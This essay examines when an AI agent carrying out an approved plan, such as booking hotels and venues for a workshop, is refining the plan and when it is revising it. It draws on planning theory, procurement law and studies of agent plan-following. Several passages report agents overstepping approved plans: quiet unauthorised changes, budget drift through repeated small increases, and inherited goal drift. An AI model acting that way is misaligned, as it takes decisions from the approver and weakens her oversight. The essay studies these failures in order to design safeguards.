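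The two approaches would probably lead to the same verdict on the €4,000 hotel if the agent had read the registration form. They differ more over choices such as the serviced flats. Under the Model Spec, the agent would check whether the subgoals and costs the approver had confirmed included other kinds of lodging, and would have to ask if they didn't. Under the constitution, it would judge what she most plausibly meant by "hotel", and could treat the matter as open if the context suggested she didn't care. A confirmed scope is easier to check afterwards, but somebody has to write it before the work begins, when the approver knows least about what will come up, and its terms will need interpreting too.

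Different models may also interpret the same terms differently. He and colleagues tried two remedies on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They clarified ambiguous rules, and they told the models which method of interpretation to follow. Both remedies made a panel of interpreters' judgments more consistent. Consistency doesn't guarantee a good reading, since the whole panel could agree that the plan's wording covers the €4,000 hotel. An approver could apply the second remedy by adding a sentence to the plan, such as "If in doubt about lodging, go by what the speakers need, and ask me before spending more than €5,000."

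## When does filling in a plan become changing it?

An agent's discretion covers the open parts of a plan, not the settled ones. The boundary is sharp in principle, since a refinement keeps every settled element and a revision drops or replaces at least one. Kambhampati, Knoblock and Yang (1995), in *Planning as refinement search*, observe that most classical planning programs only refine their plans, adding constraints without retracting any.

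The same step can refine one plan and revise another. Suppose the approved plan is to book "a venue in the city". The agent chooses the library, then finds that the college has better microphones and switches before paying for anything. The switch revises the agent's own latest plan but only refines the approved one, which allowed either venue. An agent can therefore change its own choices freely, but only if its records distinguish them from the approver's.

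Extra steps are harder to classify. Since a completion may contain steps the plan doesn't list, an agent that organises a workshop and also a press conference has, formally, only refined the plan. Two papers that measure whether agents follow plans treat such steps differently. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) counts a plan as kept if the agent carries out its steps in order, whatever else it does in between. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) deducts points for added phases. Its standard plan for repairing software has four phases: find the bug, reproduce it, patch the code and validate the patch. An agent that completes all four in order and adds a fifth scores 1 for coverage, 1 for order and 4/5 for fidelity. Its overall score is the cube root of the product of these three scores, about 0.93.

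Neither rule suits an approver very well. She presumably doesn't mind if the agent reads extra hotel reviews, but she would mind the press conference. She cares about what the extra step affects, so Morgan's frame, which lists what a program may change, is a better guide than a count of steps.

### What the plan settled

The formal distinction between refining and revising a plan is hard to apply when the plan's wording doesn't show which elements are settled. Suppose one line reads "Station Hotel, ten minutes' walk from the venue, €6,500". The name may be a decision or only an example of the kind of hotel the agent will look for. The price may be a limit or a forecast. If the agent books a different hotel at the same distance for €6,900, it has revised the plan on some of these readings and refined it on others.

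Replacing an illustration with another of the same kind is a refinement. A forecast can turn out wrong without the agent replacing anything. Suppose the plan predicts a total of €9,000 under a €12,000 limit, but the bookings come to €11,500. The agent is still within the limit, so it doesn't need new permission to spend the money. But the approver may have accepted the plan because she meant to spend the €3,000 she expected to be left on students' travel, so the agent should tell her that the forecast was wrong before it commits the money.

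The same difficulty affects measurements of how well agents keep to their plans. Oota and colleagues had three models write plans and then work step by step with nothing enforcing the plans. The models kept to their declared steps in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark, and did worse with longer plans. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, Qwen3.6-35B kept 59% of plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with more than ten. The models often departed from their plans, but not every departure revised something settled, because some declared steps are forecasts. An agent that plans to check two hotel websites and finds a suitable room on the first has no reason to open the second. A test that requires every step would still count skipping it as a departure.

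Procurement law has a test that depends less on wording. Under the European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), a change to a public contract is substantial if including it in the original terms would have let in other bidders or led the authority to accept a different tender. By analogy, a detail counts as settled if the approver would have chosen a different plan without it. She would probably have accepted the same plan with another hotel ten minutes away, but perhaps not with an online workshop.

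This test requires the agent to guess what she would have done. Marking the settled items when she approves the plan would be safer, although she may not know then which ones will matter. The test also works poorly for a series of changes, none of which would have affected her choice by itself.

### Small changes that add up

Strict refinements can't drift. If an agent refines P₀ into P₁, P₁ into P₂ and so on, then

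⟨⟨Pₙ⟩⟩ ⊂ … ⊂ ⟨⟨P₁⟩⟩ ⊂ ⟨⟨P₀⟩⟩

so every completion of the latest plan is also a completion of the first. An agent that checks each step only against the latest version will still be inside the original plan after a hundred steps. This guarantee assumes that the words keep their meaning. If the agent reads "central" a little more loosely each time a hotel turns out to be full, the text stays the same while the set of completions grows.

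Closeness gives no such guarantee, because each version can be close to the last while the latest is far from the first. Suppose the agent may raise the spending limit by up to 10% without asking, and it measures each increase against the current limit:

| Increase | New limit | Rise over the previous limit | Rise over the original €12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €13,200 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | €14,520 | 10% | 21% |
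| Third | €15,972 | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | €17,569 | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | €19,326 | 10% | 61% |

Every increase passes if the agent compares it with the current plan, but the second already fails if the agent compares the new limit with the original plan.

The European Union's directive contains rules of both kinds. It allows an authority to change a supply or service contract without a new tendering procedure if the change is worth less than 10% of the initial value and less than a fixed threshold. Successive changes count together toward both limits. The directive also allows increases of up to 50% of the original price for some necessary additions and for needs that a diligent authority could not have foreseen, but this cap applies to each change separately, so two such changes could double the price. The directive forbids authorities to use successive changes to get round its rules,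 but enforcing this requires someone to judge the purpose of the changes.

A cumulative cap is easier to check, though it can miss changes that cancel out. The 10% rule uses the net value of all changes, so adding €1,200 to catering and cutting €1,200 from speakers' travel would count as zero. The directive has a separate condition that a change must not alter the overall nature of the contract. An approver needs a similar condition, because an agent could turn a workshop into a banquet without increasing total spending.

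The agent should compare its plan with the last version the approver accepted, which may be neither the original plan nor the last version the agent wrote. If she has already agreed to raise the price from €12,000 to €13,200, a comparison with €12,000 would flag a change she has accepted. But if each request mentions only the latest 10% increase, she might agree to five in a row and end up paying €19,326 for a workshop she would have refused at that price. She is entitled to agree to each increase, but a fair request would also show the total change since the first plan.

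Language models can drift from their original goal when their recent history favours a different one. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit from a simulated share portfolio, while messages in the simulation pressed them to cut emissions instead. The models they tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps, except for the older GPT-4o-mini. But when the other models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after that model had drifted, several continued the drift, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the profit goal.

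In a related test, the instructions told the models to cut emissions at first and then switch to profit. When models took over after GPT-4o-mini had missed the switch, they put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. An agent that takes over a half-organised workshop could make the same mistake by sticking to the budget from then on but keeping the bookings that had exceeded it.

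Repeating the original plan appears to help an agent follow it. When Liu and colleagues inserted the plan into a coding agent's context every five steps, the agent violated it less and fixed more bugs. The researchers supplied these plans, so no user had approved them, and the agent could still ignore them. A user who had approved a plan would want both the reminder and a check that stops the agent when it departs from the plan.

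### New beliefs and new intentions

When a plan has to change, the agent must decide how much of it to change. In *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, Kambhampati and Hendler (1992) studied how a planner can modify an existing plan when the problem, the expected state of the world or the plan's structure changes. Logics of intention revision address a similar problem by tracking an agent's beliefs and intentions together. In *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, an agent stays committed to its intended actions as long as they cohere with its beliefs, meaning that it can carry them out with their preconditions satisfied.

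The first case is a new belief. After booking the college, the agent learns that the hall has flooded. It updates its beliefs and checks which intentions no longer fit them. It can't use the hall, so it can't print programmes with the hall's address either, and it drops both intentions. It keeps the date, the hotel and the caterer because they still fit. This is the formal counterpart of stability, since the agent reconsiders only the intentions that the news has made impossible.

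A plan can remain coherent in this sense when it is no longer worth carrying out. Suppose the main speaker withdraws. The workshop can still go ahead and all the preconditions of the agent's bookings still hold, so the agent keeps its commitments, but the approver might well want to cancel. For the agent to notice this, its designer has to record why the approver wanted the workshop, as Cohen and Levesque did when they made a goal depend on a further condition.

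A new intention can force the agent to change existing ones. Suppose the approver asks the agent to add a public lecture costing €3,000 when only €1,000 of the budget is left. The agent could move to a cheaper hotel, cancel the dinner or give up recording the talks. If each option would save €2,000, each restores coherence with one change, so the agent can't choose between them by changing as little as possible. It needs a ranking of its intentions, which should be the approver's.

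In the standard theory of belief revision, a new belief takes priority over older beliefs that conflict with it. Giving new intentions the same priority makes sense when they come from the approver, who may change her own plan, but it would be a serious mistake when they come from the agent. An agent that formed an intention to use serviced flats could then discard the approved hotel because the two conflict. These logics describe how to restore coherence after a change, but a designer must add a rule about who may make the change.

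Deployed safeguards tend to avoid the problem by not revising the plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys systems that enforce safety rules on agents. When a plan breaks a rule, nearly all of them block the action, log it and carry on, or abort the task. One exception, Agent-C, replaces the forbidden tool call with a permitted one. The survey also discusses plan repair, which makes a failing plan valid again while changing it as little as possible. Repair works on formal plans, so an agent that plans in ordinary language would have to translate its plan into a formal one and translate the result back.

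Even a minimal repair can change something the approver had already decided. If a safeguard blocked a payment to the approved hotel and paid a different one instead, the new booking might be safe, but she would not have agreed to that hotel.

### A better option the approver never saw

An agent that keeps working after approval will sometimes find something better than what the plan contains. *Evaluating new options in the context of existing plans* (2001) builds on Bratman's theory to analyse how much such an option is worth. Standard theories of choice evaluate options in isolation. This analysis evaluates them against the agent's existing plans, which may be partial and can make an option more or less attractive than it would be alone. A simple way to express the idea is:

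value of x in context = value of the plan with x − value of the plan without x

Suppose the approved plan names the €7,000 hotel, and the agent has paid a non-refundable deposit of €800. A new hotel with step-free access then opens at €5,500. It is €1,500 cheaper, but it is across the river from the library, where the workshop will take place, so the speakers would need €900 of taxis. Switching would now cost €6,400, which is €200 more than the €6,200 it would take to keep the old hotel. If the agent had booked the college for the workshop instead, nobody would need a taxi, because the college is next door to the new hotel, and switching would save €700.

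The result also depends on whose plans provide the context. The agent's records contain the deposit and the venue, but may not include the approver's plan to meet a sponsor for breakfast at the old hotel. An option that is better given the agent's plans can therefore be worse given hers, so the agent has good reason to ask before switching, even when its arithmetic is correct.

The agent must ask her before booking the new hotel because she had settled on a particular one. If the plan had said "a step-free hotel for up to €7,000", the agent could have booked the new one without asking, even if she had seen none of the hotels. With the college booked, the agent should tell her that she could save €700 and, if it can, place a free provisional hold on the new hotel while she decides. She may not want to hear about every saving of €20, so she could also set a minimum below which the agent keeps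 to the plan without interrupting her.

### Who may reopen the plan

When the same person makes a plan and carries it out, new information reaches the person whose decision it affects. *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & Division of Deliberative Labor* (Ferrero 2010) describes when such a person may rely on an earlier decision without reconsidering it. The earlier self must not have been irrational or weak-willed, and must have decided from the practical standpoint that the person still holds. The conditions for deliberating, such as the available time and information, must not have improved since then. The person must also reasonably expect that deliberating again under equally good conditions would lead to the same conclusion.

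An approved plan often fails the second condition. By Thursday the agent may know much more about the hotels than the approver did on Monday. In Ferrero's single-person case, relevant new information would be a reason to reconsider the old decision. But as with the serviced flats, the agent's better information doesn't entitle it to decide for the approver, so it should return the question to her.

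Ferrero's account suggests why an agent should ask the approver even when it is almost certain that she would switch hotels. Relying on a decision is justified because it stands in for the person's own deliberation, and a prediction of how she would decide does not do this. The prediction may also leave out the breakfast with the sponsor. But Ferrero points out that better conditions for deliberating don't help if they are unavailable when someone has to act. If the approver is on a long flight when the hotel cancels, the agent may have to choose a replacement before she lands. It seems reasonable to let it make a booking that she can cancel, and to require it to tell her at the first opportunity.

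Users do complain when agents take this power for themselves. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 failure reports from Reddit posts about AI agents. In 11.5% of them, an agent departed from the expected course of its work, such as a plan it had agreed with the user. The researchers paraphrased one complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." Only 0.5% described the opposite failure, in which an agent did not adapt when circumstances changed.

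These figures don't show that unauthorised changes are over twenty times as common as excessive rigidity, because when Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures that appeared most often on Reddit were not reliably the ones most users had experienced. The complaint about quiet changes still matters, because an agent that announces a revision at least gives the approver a chance to object.

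She can also hand over part of the power to reconsider by including a condition in the plan. The plan might say that the agent will book the Station Hotel but, if the hotel cancels, may book any step-free hotel for up to €8,000. Booking such a hotel after a cancellation is then a refinement, because the approver has already considered that possibility and the plan she approved allows for it. Without the condition, the same booking would be a revision.

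How much power such a clause gives the agent depends on who judges whether the condition holds. "If the hotel cancels in writing" leaves the agent little to decide, while "if the hotel proves unsuitable" lets it reopen the choice at almost any time. The European Union's directive permits contract changes of any value under clauses agreed at the outset, but the clauses must be clear, precise and unequivocal. They must state what may change and under what conditions, and they may not allow changes to the contract's overall nature.

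An approver could also authorize the agent to stop but not to choose a replacement, for example by writing "If a speaker withdraws, make no more payments until I reply." This would suit the loss of the main speaker, where she may want to cancel, better than the loss of a hotel the night before the workshop. She can't write a clause for every event, since one reason she left the plan partial was that she didn't know what would happen. If a clause lets the agent raise the budget, it should cap the total, such as "no more than €13,200 for the whole workshop", because an agent allowed to add 10% whenever a booking falls through could do so five times.
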